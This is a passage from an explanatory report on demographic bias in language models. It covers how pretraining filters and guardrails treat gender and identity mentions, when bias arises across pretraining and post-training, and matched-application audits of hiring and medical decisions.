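| C4's blocklist, mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier used for OLMo's first corpus | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

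The blocklist and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, while the quality filters removed mentions of men more often. The quality filters affected the overall balance more because they removed much more. Women accounted for about 21% of mentions before filtering. The blocklist lowered that share by about 0.3 percentage points, and the Reddit-based quality filter raised it to about 25%. Most of the imbalance was already in the crawl, or in Wikidata, which lists more men than women.

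The blocklist and the toxicity filters also changed the kinds of women who appeared in the corpus. Among Western women, they removed pornographic actors most often, although that was not one of the group's most common occupations. Among post-colonial women, modelling was one of the most affected occupations. Removing such passages may be right in many cases, but it makes these women rarer in the corpus. Developers can't rely on quality filters to remove abuse instead, because about nine-tenths of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful passed the Wikipedia-based filter, and 69% passed the Reddit-based one.

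### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

A guardrail is a model that checks another model's inputs and outputs during use. A builder may add one to an agent, so text about a group can be filtered out before training and blocked again during use. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrails and four filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin.

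Of the four filters, only C4's blocklist flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people much more often than those that mentioned cisgender people (76.8% against 48.5%). HateBase flagged transgender mentions less often (3.5% against 5.7%), a toxicity classifier showed little difference, and the fourth filter flagged almost nothing. All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, flagged 68.3% of transgender mentions and 43.6% of cisgender ones. C4's blocklist also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men (61.4% against 47.3%).

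The percentages are far too high to be shares of ordinary web text, given that the same blocklist removed only 1.6% to 4.2% of mentions in the earlier experiment. Stranisci and colleagues write that they calculated the rates on sentences that at least one filter had flagged. If so, the blocklist accounts for a larger share of the flags on transgender mentions than on cisgender ones, which does not by itself show that transgender mentions are more likely to be flagged. But the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%, and the total would be at least 100% if every sentence had been flagged. The direction of the difference is therefore more informative than its size. The comparison also does not control for topic. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of Central American mentions, a rate so high that many of them may come from sexual advertising.

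Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, they would have kept a description of how doctors examine warts, which one filter had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures are not error rates for web text in general. Two students from one field also cannot represent the groups concerned. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but their κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.46.

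Frontier developers may not use any of these four filters. Anthropic, for example, has described an experiment in which software scored every pretraining document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold, to weaken dangerous capabilities while leaving useful ones intact. Without the filter or the data, outsiders cannot tell whether such a filter would spare most of the sentences that C4's blocklist removes or have biases of its own.

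### Too little text and misleading text

A corpus can under-represent a group by containing too little text by or about its members, or misrepresent the group by containing text that gives a false picture of it, for example when lyrics and advertisements stand in for everyday speech. Because a model learns its associations from the text in the corpus, the two faults probably lead to different errors. A triage agent whose model was trained on little African American Language may misinterpret a patient's account of the symptoms. If most of the African American Language in the training data is caricature, the agent may interpret the words correctly but draw false conclusions about the patient. These consequences are plausible but unmeasured, because none of the audits trained models on differently filtered corpora and compared their decisions.

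The simplest remedy for under-representation is to filter less, which may reduce performance only slightly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares strict and loose filters on a small pool of web text and concludes that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to poor-quality documents. The developers of the Laguna models kept some medium- and lower-quality text to preserve variety. But looser filtering can make misrepresentation worse. In C4, the annotators found stereotyped and inappropriate content more often in texts the blocklist had removed than in texts it had kept.

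Removing toxic text can therefore help and harm the same group. A model trained on fewer slurs and less degrading pornography has less of either to repeat, but filtering by these words can also remove text in which members of the group reclaim a slur, describe abuse or look for medical advice. The two students faced this conflict over sex work. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because sex workers would not be represented without them. Stranisci and Hardmeier note from earlier research that filtering can also make a model worse at recognising abuse. That would matter for an agent that sorts complaints of workplace harassment.

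Correcting misrepresentation requires better sources, which filtering cannot supply. Deas and colleagues recommend that developers of models for medicine and law choose sources with speakers of African American Language. They warn that collecting more text without the speakers' consent could expose private information or spread further caricatures. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English, so a model may need to understand African American Language without imitating it.

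## When a model acquires demographic bias

Filtering determines which text reaches a model, and training on that text shapes the model's preferences. Researchers disagree about whether the bias that affects decisions comes from pretraining or post-training. The answer matters to builders because they can sometimes add to a model's post-training but can almost never change its pretraining.

### From word counts to preferences

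A model learns associations from how often words occur together. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two words x and y share a passage with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of passages that contain each word, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both. A PMI of 0 means the words appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 means twice as often, and −1 means half as often.

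Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 short passages. "Nurse" appears in 1,000 of them, "he" in 40,000 and "she" in 20,000. No passage containing "nurse" contains both pronouns.

| Pair | Passages expected by chance | Actual passages | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, he | 40 | 20 | log₂(20/40) = −1 |
| nurse, she | 20 | 80 | log₂(80/20) = 2 |

The two values differ by 3, so relative to chance, "nurse" is 2³, or eight, times as strongly tied to "she" as to "he".

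Pretraining rewards a model for learning this. PMI also equals the logarithm of p(y | x) / p(y), the factor by which seeing one word changes the probability of the other. Suppose a model has to predict the pronoun in the 100 passages that contain "nurse" and either "he" or "she". If it knows only that "he" is twice as common as "she" overall, its total loss, the sum of −log₂ p, is about 138 bits. Giving each pronoun a probability of 50% lowers the loss to 100 bits. Giving "she" 80% and "he" 20%, matching their shares of these passages, lowers it to 72 bits, the minimum for a model with no other clues. The optimisation procedure therefore pushes the model's predictions past an even split to the proportions in the corpus.

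A real model uses all the preceding words, so if the text has already called a nurse Daniel, the model will probably predict "he". The association influences the model most when the text leaves a question unanswered, as a short résumé often does.

The same pattern appears at full scale. *How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the proportions of men and women in different occupations in Dolma, an open training corpus, with those in text generated by the pretrained-only version of OLMo 7B. The proportions matched closely, although the model gave women a smaller share than the corpus did in every occupation.

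### Bias over the course of pretraining

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (November 2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints from several families of open models. They used StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 sentence pairs. On both, scores above 50% indicate a preference for the stereotype.

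OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, scored 46.1% on CrowS-Pairs before any training. It reached 54.9% after 10,000 steps, about 0.5% of pretraining, and 58.1% after 130,000 steps, or 6.82%. The rest of pretraining raised the score by less than two points, to 59.7%, although the model was still learning other things. Its accuracy on a test of school science questions rose from 32% to 37% over the same period. The CrowS-Pairs score was unchanged after post-training. The 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 and the 1B version of Pythia, an older open family, also acquired most of their bias early.

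An untrained model has learned nothing about any group, yet it preferred the stereotype in only 21% of the pairs about religion. This is probably because of the wording. An untrained model gives all tokens similar probabilities, so its choice depends on how the software splits each sentence into tokens. By the end of pretraining, the religion score had risen to 43%. The model had moved a long way towards the stereotypes, although its score would suggest a bias against them if 50% were taken as neutral.

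Yahia and colleagues then checked whether the models' preferences matched word associations in their training data. One StereoSet-style pair describes Italy as full of "lazy" or "diligent" people. For each such pair, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the group word and the stereotyped term, then subtracted the PMI between the group word and the opposite term. They counted how often the words appeared within 40 words of each other in samples of the models' own training corpora, and added one to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero when two words never appeared together.

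Yahia and colleagues found that models tended to show stronger stereotyped preferences for pairs with stronger stereotyped associations in the corpus. The correlation was absent in the untrained models, was consistently significant from step 2,000, and changed little after the early rise. It remained after they controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation cannot prove that the co-occurrences caused the preferences, but the timing is consistent with that explanation, because the models were learning to predict ordinary text during the same steps.

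Post-training also left the internal mechanism of the bias largely unchanged. In small models from three families, Yahia and colleagues scrambled the model's representation of the group word, which disrupted its preference for the stereotype. They then restored the internal values one position at a time to see which ones brought the preference back. The same positions and layers mattered before and after post-training. Values copied between the pretrained-only and post-trained versions restored the preference about as well as each version's own values. The strength of the preference changed somewhat, but in no consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

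### Different data and different random seeds

If bias comes from the corpus, developers might be able to reduce it by choosing better data. Yahia and colleagues tested this on 25 models of about a billion parameters each, which another team had trained in the same way on different mixtures of text. Every model scored above 50% on both benchmarks, with scores from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet.

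Most changes to the training data improved some bias scores but worsened others or left them unchanged. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. Leaving out FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for physical appearance. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. It raised the StereoSet score for both corpora.

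One strict filter, which kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational, did lower both overall scores. The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2% to 52.0%, and the StereoSet score fell from 61.9% to 60.0%, though the StereoSet difference was within the margins of error. The filter used the same classifier as FineWeb-Edu, the corpus in which Deas and colleagues found the smallest share of African American Language. It might therefore reduce a model's stereotypes about some people while also reducing its knowledge of how they speak.

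Chance also affects bias scores. A random seed is the number that sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their seed had overall CrowS-Pairs scores up to 3.9 points apart. Some of the smaller differences between the 25 data mixtures may therefore be noise, especially as each mixture had only one seed.

Scores for individual traits varied much more than the total score. Across the ten seeds, scores ranged from 45.8% to 65.3% for physical appearance and from 37.4% to 48.4% for age. These categories have only 72 and 91 pairs, so their scores are less stable. The seed that scored closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs did not score closest on StereoSet, so a developer cannot simply train several models and keep a "fair" one.

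More targeted changes to the corpus have reduced bias in very small models. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained models on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. The bias in these models also appeared early and then levelled off. Adding a gender-reversed copy of every sentence with a gendered word clearly reduced the average score on the two stereotype benchmarks, while duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced it only slightly. Deleting toxic sentences, about 3% of the corpus, also lowered bias, while deleting as many harmless ones did not lower it as much.

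These controls make it likely that the balancing and the removal of toxic text caused the improvement. But Trhlik and colleagues averaged the two benchmarks into one score, which can hide a type of bias that got worse. They also recommend confirming any promising method on larger models. Their models fill in missing words, while most agents use models that produce text.

### Age bias in hiring decisions

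A preference between two sentences is quite different from a decision about a person. Bone and colleagues, whose hiring study the first section introduced, compared decisions made by the pretrained-only and post-trained versions of ten open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

For each of 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, the researchers wrote ten vacancies, each with a pair of applicants. They drew the job titles, skills and degrees from distributions in real American online data. One applicant in each pair appeared in eight variations, with a name that suggested a Black or white man or woman and a graduation date that implied an age under 35 or over 45. Each model made every choice 20 times, with the varied applicant listed first half the time. This required 121,600 calls (76 × 10 × 8 × 20) per version of a model.

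Bone and colleagues fitted a linear regression to each model's choices:

callback rate = β₁·Black + β₂·female + β₃·older + ω·match + occupation + error

The callback rate is the share of the 20 trials in which the model chose the varied applicant. "Match" stands for three measures of how much better that applicant's job title, degree and skills fitted the vacancy than the rival's did. Each β is the gap between two groups, so a β₃ of −0.05 means the model called back older applicants 5 percentage points less often than younger ones. A second regression combined all the models and added a coefficient, λ, for the change in each gap after post-training.

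For age, λ was −0.036, the drop of 3.6 percentage points given in the first section. The pretrained-only versions called back older applicants 2.1 points less often than younger ones, and the post-trained versions 5.7 points less often. The changes for race (1.5 points in favour of Black applicants) and gender (1.1 points in favour of female applicants) were smaller and came largely from a few models. Without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the change for race was close to zero.

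Post-training also made the models better at screening applicants. How well applicants matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates for the pretrained-only versions and 16.5% for the post-trained versions. Race, gender and age explained about 1.5% for both.

This improvement complicates the comparison. The pretrained-only versions of some models, including Granite 4, Moonlight and Nemotron Nano 3, barely responded to the applicants' skills. They also showed almost no age gap, but a model that chooses nearly at random will show little gap between any two groups. The five models whose pretrained-only versions responded most strongly to skills are more informative. Among these, the age gap widened after post-training in three (Ernie 4.5, GLM 4 and Olmo 3) and narrowed in two (Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5). The evidence that post-training creates age bias is therefore weaker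 than the wider gap in eight of the ten models suggests.

The graduation date may also have conveyed more than age. Each profile listed a single job title, which stayed the same when the date changed, so an older "project engineer" may have seemed to have taken longer to reach that post. Part of the gap might then reflect an assumption about career progress, though the older applicant would still lose the interview.

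### Applicants whom nearly every model turns down

An applicant rejected by one employer may do better with the next if each employer has its own prejudices and preferences, but may be rejected everywhere if employers rely on models that make similar choices. Bone and colleagues call this rejection across employers systemic exclusion. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models called them back in fewer than half of the trials.

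The systemic exclusion rate was 5.6% for the pretrained-only versions and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. For comparison, if ten models decided independently and each turned down half the applicants, about 1% of applicants would be turned down by nine or more models.

Most of the increase came from the post-trained models agreeing much more about who was qualified, not from demographic bias. They agreed only slightly more about which groups to favour. The agreement about qualifications is partly a good sign, since competent recruiters would also judge a weak applicant similarly, but it still leaves that applicant with fewer chances.

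The differences between groups reflect bias, because every group had the same set of applications. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% in the pretrained-only models and from 12.2% to 21.7% in the post-trained models. The post-trained models excluded an average of 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was 5.4 percentage points in the pretrained-only models and 9.5 in the post-trained models, while the ratio between their exclusion rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Bone and colleagues describe this as growing inequality, which is accurate for the gap and the number of people affected, but not for the ratio.

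The exclusion rate also depends on the format. When the researchers asked the models to rate applicants one at a time from 1 to 10, the post-trained versions' exclusion rates ranged from 47% to 55% across groups. The age effect was in the same direction but small, at 0.075 of a rating point. The 17.3% figure therefore applies to choices between two applicants and is not a forecast of how many people employers will shut out.

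### Pretraining or post-training

Three teams have tested versions of OLMo at successive stages of post-training, and their results seem to conflict. In the table below, the first row gives the results before post-training, and each later row gives the results at the end of a stage.

| Stage | Stereotype score for age, OLMo 2 1B | Age gap in callbacks, Olmo 3 32B | Odds of assuming a worker is a woman, OLMo 3 7B |
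|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained-only version | 60.4% | −5.1 points | 1 (reference) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.4% | −10.1 points | 2.31 |
| Preference tuning | 60.4% | −9.4 points | 2.77 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.4% | −9.3 points | 3.14 |

The first column of results is from Yahia and colleagues and the second from Bone and colleagues. In the hiring test, supervised fine-tuning doubled the age gap, and the later stages hardly changed it. On the stereotype benchmark, supervised fine-tuning had no effect on the age score.

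The third column comes from *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), which had OLMo 3 7B write stories about fictional workers, given an occupation and a level of education but no gender. Another model then identified the worker's gender in each story. Every stage of post-training raised the odds that the worker was a woman. An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise an even chance to about 76%. Yet the occupational stereotypes of the pretrained-only version persisted.

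A model can shift towards women in general and still treat some jobs as more female than others. A stereotype benchmark compares one association with another, so it can miss a shift that affects both, whereas a selection rate depends directly on that shift. This may explain why post-training seems to change stereotype benchmark results little and selection rates a good deal.

The fine-tuning data do not obviously explain the shift. Gadhia and colleagues found that the data contained only 7.7% more female than male words and mentioned most of the 15 occupations they studied mainly with men. Some of the change may come from the prompts, because the pretrained-only version had to continue a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction. That difference cannot explain the further rises after supervised fine-tuning, since all the later versions received the same instruction.

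The studies also differ in model size, since Yahia and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and most of the models in the hiring study were at least twice that size. The stereotype pairs mention age openly, as in a sentence about whether old people can learn new tricks, whereas the hiring profiles only imply it through a date. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, whose questions are closer to decisions, but their smaller models tended to choose the same answer letter whatever the question. Running both kinds of test on every checkpoint of one large model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tests and how much from the models.

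*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings. The researchers fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated this with three random seeds and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. These included anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an answer, and stereotyping, so the study is only partly about demographic bias.

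Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are more distinct. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by pretraining, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data and 0.014 when they grouped them at random. Even a score of 0.104 means that the groups overlapped heavily. The researchers fine-tuned the models by adjusting only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute but might have understated the effect of instruction data. However, they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned.

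Itzhak and colleagues distinguish latent bias, a tendency acquired in pretraining, from observed bias, which appears in a model's answers. One of their tests measured how much the plausibility of a conclusion influences a model's judgment of a valid argument. On a scale from −1 to 1, OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03 after pretraining alone, and −0.32 and 0.50 after fine-tuning. Most of the models fine-tuned on the other model's instruction data still moved in the direction of their own pretraining. In a summary of the paper, Itzhak and colleagues write that fine-tuning brought out such biases and did not introduce them.

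Olmo's age gap partly fits this account. More than half of the final gap was present before post-training, and fine-tuning may have taught the model to act on an association it already had. But the gap in favour of women stayed at 2.6 points during supervised fine-tuning, and a 2-point gap in favour of Black applicants disappeared. Both should have grown if fine-tuning simply made the model more responsive to everything in a profile, so it must have affected age differently. The studies do not show which examples were responsible.

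The evidence suggests that models acquire most of their demographic associations in pretraining, and that post-training affects how strongly they act on them. The claim about pretraining is better supported, because it rests on many checkpoints and on experiments that changed the training data. For hiring, the evidence about post-training comes from ten pairs of models and a single model with results for each stage.

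### Choosing among finished models

Yahia and colleagues recommend dealing with bias during pretraining, as do Itzhak and colleagues. A builder who can choose only among finished models cannot do that, and knowing more about the corpus would be of limited help. The ten Pythia models had identical data and settings, yet some of their scores for individual traits differed by more than ten points, so a lender could not determine how a particular model treats older borrowers from even a complete description of its corpus.

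The builder therefore has to test the finished version that the agent will use, rather than rely on results for the pretrained-only version. Olmo's age gap nearly doubled between the two. A developer can also repeat or change post-training alone. A new release may then treat applicants differently even though its corpus and cutoff are the same, so the builder should repeat the test with each update.

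Testing is worthwhile because post-trained models differ widely. Among the ten in the hiring study, the age gap ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Bone and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the training that improves a model's choices also introduces bias, but the age gap varied even between models that responded about equally strongly to applicants' skills. It was about 1 point for Qwen 3.5 and 13 points for GLM 4. On this test, a builder who chose Qwen 3.5 would have avoided most of the age gap without making the agent less responsive to skills. The ranking might change with other occupations, countries or instructions, so the builder would have to test the models on the agent's own cases.

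Bone and colleagues suggest that firms fine-tune models on their own data, partly so that different employers' models make less similar mistakes. This is risky because Olmo's age gap grew during supervised fine-tuning. A builder who fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions should compare its selection rates by age, as well as by race and gender, before and after fine-tuning.

Systemic exclusion is harder for one builder to deal with. An employer can measure how its own agent treats older applicants, but it cannot see whether other employers also reject the people it turns down. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators run standard audits across firms to find out how closely their decisions agree.

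## Testing decisions with applications that differ only in the person

Bone and colleagues measured age bias by giving models the same profile with different graduation dates. This is a matched-application test, a method economists developed to study human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, some under names common among White Americans and some under names common among Black Americans. The White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put that gap at about 3.2 percentage points, on a callback rate of 6.5%. They also cite a later experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

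To test a model, a researcher writes or collects cases, changes only the name or another demographic cue, submits each version several times and compares the decisions. An employer who received the same résumé under eight names would notice, but a model processes each version in a separate call with no record of the others, so the researcher can compare decisions across versions of the same case.

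### Calculating the gap

The estimate is the mean, over all cases, of the decision under one identity minus the decision under the other:

gap = (1/n) Σ [yᵢ(A) − yᵢ(B)]

Here n is the number of cases, and yᵢ(A) is the share of runs in which the model decides case i favourably under identity A. Suppose a model screens five invented applicants ten times under each of two names.

| Applicant | Shortlisted as A | Shortlisted as B | Difference |
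|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every requirement | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Has slightly too little experience | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | +0.2 |
| Has the right skills but an unrelated degree | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | −0.1 |
| Has a long gap in employment | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | +0.2 |
| Lacks a required licence | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.3, so the gap is 0.3/5 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points in favour of A. All of it comes from the three borderline applicants. A test made up of obvious cases would show little bias, no matter how the model treated borderline ones.

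Five cases are also too few to rule out chance. If the name had no effect, each of the three nonzero differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Four of the eight possible sign combinations give a mean at least 6 points from zero, so a gap this large would arise by chance half the time. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) uses the same sign-flip test and notes that with six cases the lowest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 3%, which is not low enough when a study compares seven identities with a reference patient.

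If the model evaluates each version only once, the difference within a pair is 1, 0 or −1, and only pairs with different decisions can move the gap away from zero. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 24,024 pairs of applications. It advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

Some audits instead report a flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the identity changes. This figure is hard to interpret alone, because models also give different answers to identical prompts. If a model shortlists an applicant 70% of the time, two runs on the same file will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Young and Matthews call this rate of disagreement the noise floor. They cite a clinical agent that changed its action in 8.7% of repeated pairs, and in 17.9% where the decision concerned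 controlled substances. In their own earlier audit of emergency triage, changing the patient's gender flipped between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model, but without the noise floor it is impossible to tell how many of those flips were due to gender.

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* argues that if a model gives different diagnoses to the two members of a pair, the demographic change caused the difference, though the test cannot show why. This causal claim is sound when the average difference over many pairs exceeds the noise, but not for a single pair.

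### Hiring

An, Huang and colleagues published one of the largest tests of résumé scoring in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés with random work experience, education and skills, and added names that signalled race and gender. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 70B scored the résumés from 0 to 100. According to their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

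GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.379 points higher than White men, White women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower. Differences this small change the outcome only for applicants near the passing score. With a threshold of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, An and colleagues estimate that the bias raised Black women's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lowered Black men's by 1.4.

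In the preprint *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), the difference between Black and White candidates is only 0.074 points when averaged over gender, because the advantage of Black women over White women offsets half the penalty for Black men. An audit that reported race and gender separately would not have shown that Black men were penalized most.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on real entry-level vacancies, asking for a yes or no on each applicant. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White and male names, but none of the later models significantly favoured either. The table shows the gaps in percentage points for five of the models. A positive number means the model favoured White or male applicants.

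| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The largest gap in favour of Black applicants was 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest in favour of women was 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. Both gaps for GPT-5.4 mini and the gender gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash were indistinguishable from zero.

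Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations, probably because of changes in post-training. Bone and colleagues did find a small shift towards Black and female applicants during post-training. But the older generation is a single model here, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and other tests of it gave different results. An and colleagues found that it favoured women when it gave scores instead of yes-or-no answers. The results for the later generation are firmer because they cover 13 models from eight companies. Most of those models are small or no longer current, though, so an employer using a newer one cannot assume that its gap is zero.

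Women's advantage in selection may not extend to pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns and asked several models from 2023 and 2024 whether to hire the person and what to pay. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. The pay gap was under three cents in the dollar with all industries combined. The researchers asked about hiring and pay separately, so the lower pay cannot be a reaction to the decision to hire.

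Results also depend on the kind of model. Some recruiting systems use embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their closeness to a job description. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three of these. According to the University of Washington's summary, the models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men over White men. An and colleagues found the opposite gender bias. An agent that retrieves candidates with an embedding model and then scores them with a chat model could therefore disadvantage women at the first step and men at the second.

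The choice of baseline can also mislead. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies. One Claude model rated a finance résumé higher with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name, while one Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant lower with a name from any of the three groups. These differences show the effect of having a name at all, so researchers have to compare the named groups with each other to find a racial gap.

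### A specialised hiring model

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, which found racial ratios as low as 0.640 (for OpenAI's o3-mini) in general-purpose models, also tested Match Score, a model built for hiring. Match Score's lowest racial ratio was 0.957. It was also more accurate, scoring a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best general-purpose model. All four authors work for Eightfold, which makes Match Score.

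The comparison used about 10,000 real applications from Eightfold's own audit data, with names and other personal details removed, so it was not a matched-application test. GPT-4o scored 76.6% of Asian applicants above the cut-off, the highest rate of any group, and 59.3% of Native American applicants, the lowest. The rate was 68.5% for White applicants and 65.9% for Black applicants. The ratio of 0.774 is the lowest rate divided by the highest, so it is little evidence of how GPT-4o treats Black applicants compared with White ones.

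Eightfold's result makes a specialised model worth testing, but does not show that such models are generally fairer. Success meant that a candidate received an interview or offer, or was hired. If recruiters had Match Score's ratings when they decided, the ratings may have influenced the outcomes that Match Score was credited with predicting. An independent test on another employer's applicants would be more convincing.

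### Medicine

Nearly every job applicant wants to be selected, but a scan, an admission or a psychiatric referral can help one patient and harm another. A difference in medical treatment between groups therefore does not by itself show which group is worse off.

Omar and colleagues published the best-known medical test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds. They more often recommended CT or MRI scans for patients described as high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for those described as low-income. The largest effects concerned mental health. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups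 as for others.

Triage priority varied much less. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier, 500-case version of the study, found significant differences in urgency for only two of the nine models. Llama 3.1 70B gave Black and Native American patients urgency scores about 3% higher, and Gemma 2 9B gave homeless patients scores about 3% higher. A triage agent that behaved this way would move these patients up the queue.

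Two follow-up studies by some of the same researchers reached opposite results on mental health referrals. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten models 100 cases of digestive complaints. Compared with a version that gave no background, the odds of a referral were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.63 times for Black homeless patients. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, gave twelve models 100 cases of dizziness, and referrals were 12.2 percentage points less likely for Black transgender women and 9.1 points less likely for Black homeless patients. Low-income patients were also 4 points more likely to be sent for brain imaging, whereas the emergency study had found fewer tests for them.

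The two follow-ups used different cases and different sets of models, so either difference might explain the reversal. Tessler and colleagues also found that the gaps shrank when the cases contained clearer diagnostic information. This matches the invented example above, in which only the borderline applicants' results depended on the name.

Tests that vary only race and sex have found less. In November 2026, Young and Matthews gave 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, six pain cases of their own and, for most of the models, 50 that a clinician had written. They signalled race and sex with either a name or a direct statement. None of 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for the number of tests, which guards against chance findings. Every comparison of pain scores showed equivalence to within one point on a ten-point scale.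 The results for opioids were less certain. An initial study of four models could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

A hospital's choice among these models would affect its patients' doses much more than any racial bias that the test detected. The White male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

The same 50 clinician-written cases had shown significant differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, so newer models may have improved. Results also depend on which traits are tested. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit in which models harmfully changed patients' priority because of psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but not because of race, language or insurance. The first three traits are harder to test because they can be medically relevant. For example, a doctor may reasonably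 hesitate to discharge a patient who has nowhere to recover. If a trait is relevant to the decision, the two cases differ in more than the person, and clinicians have to judge which differences in the decisions are justified.

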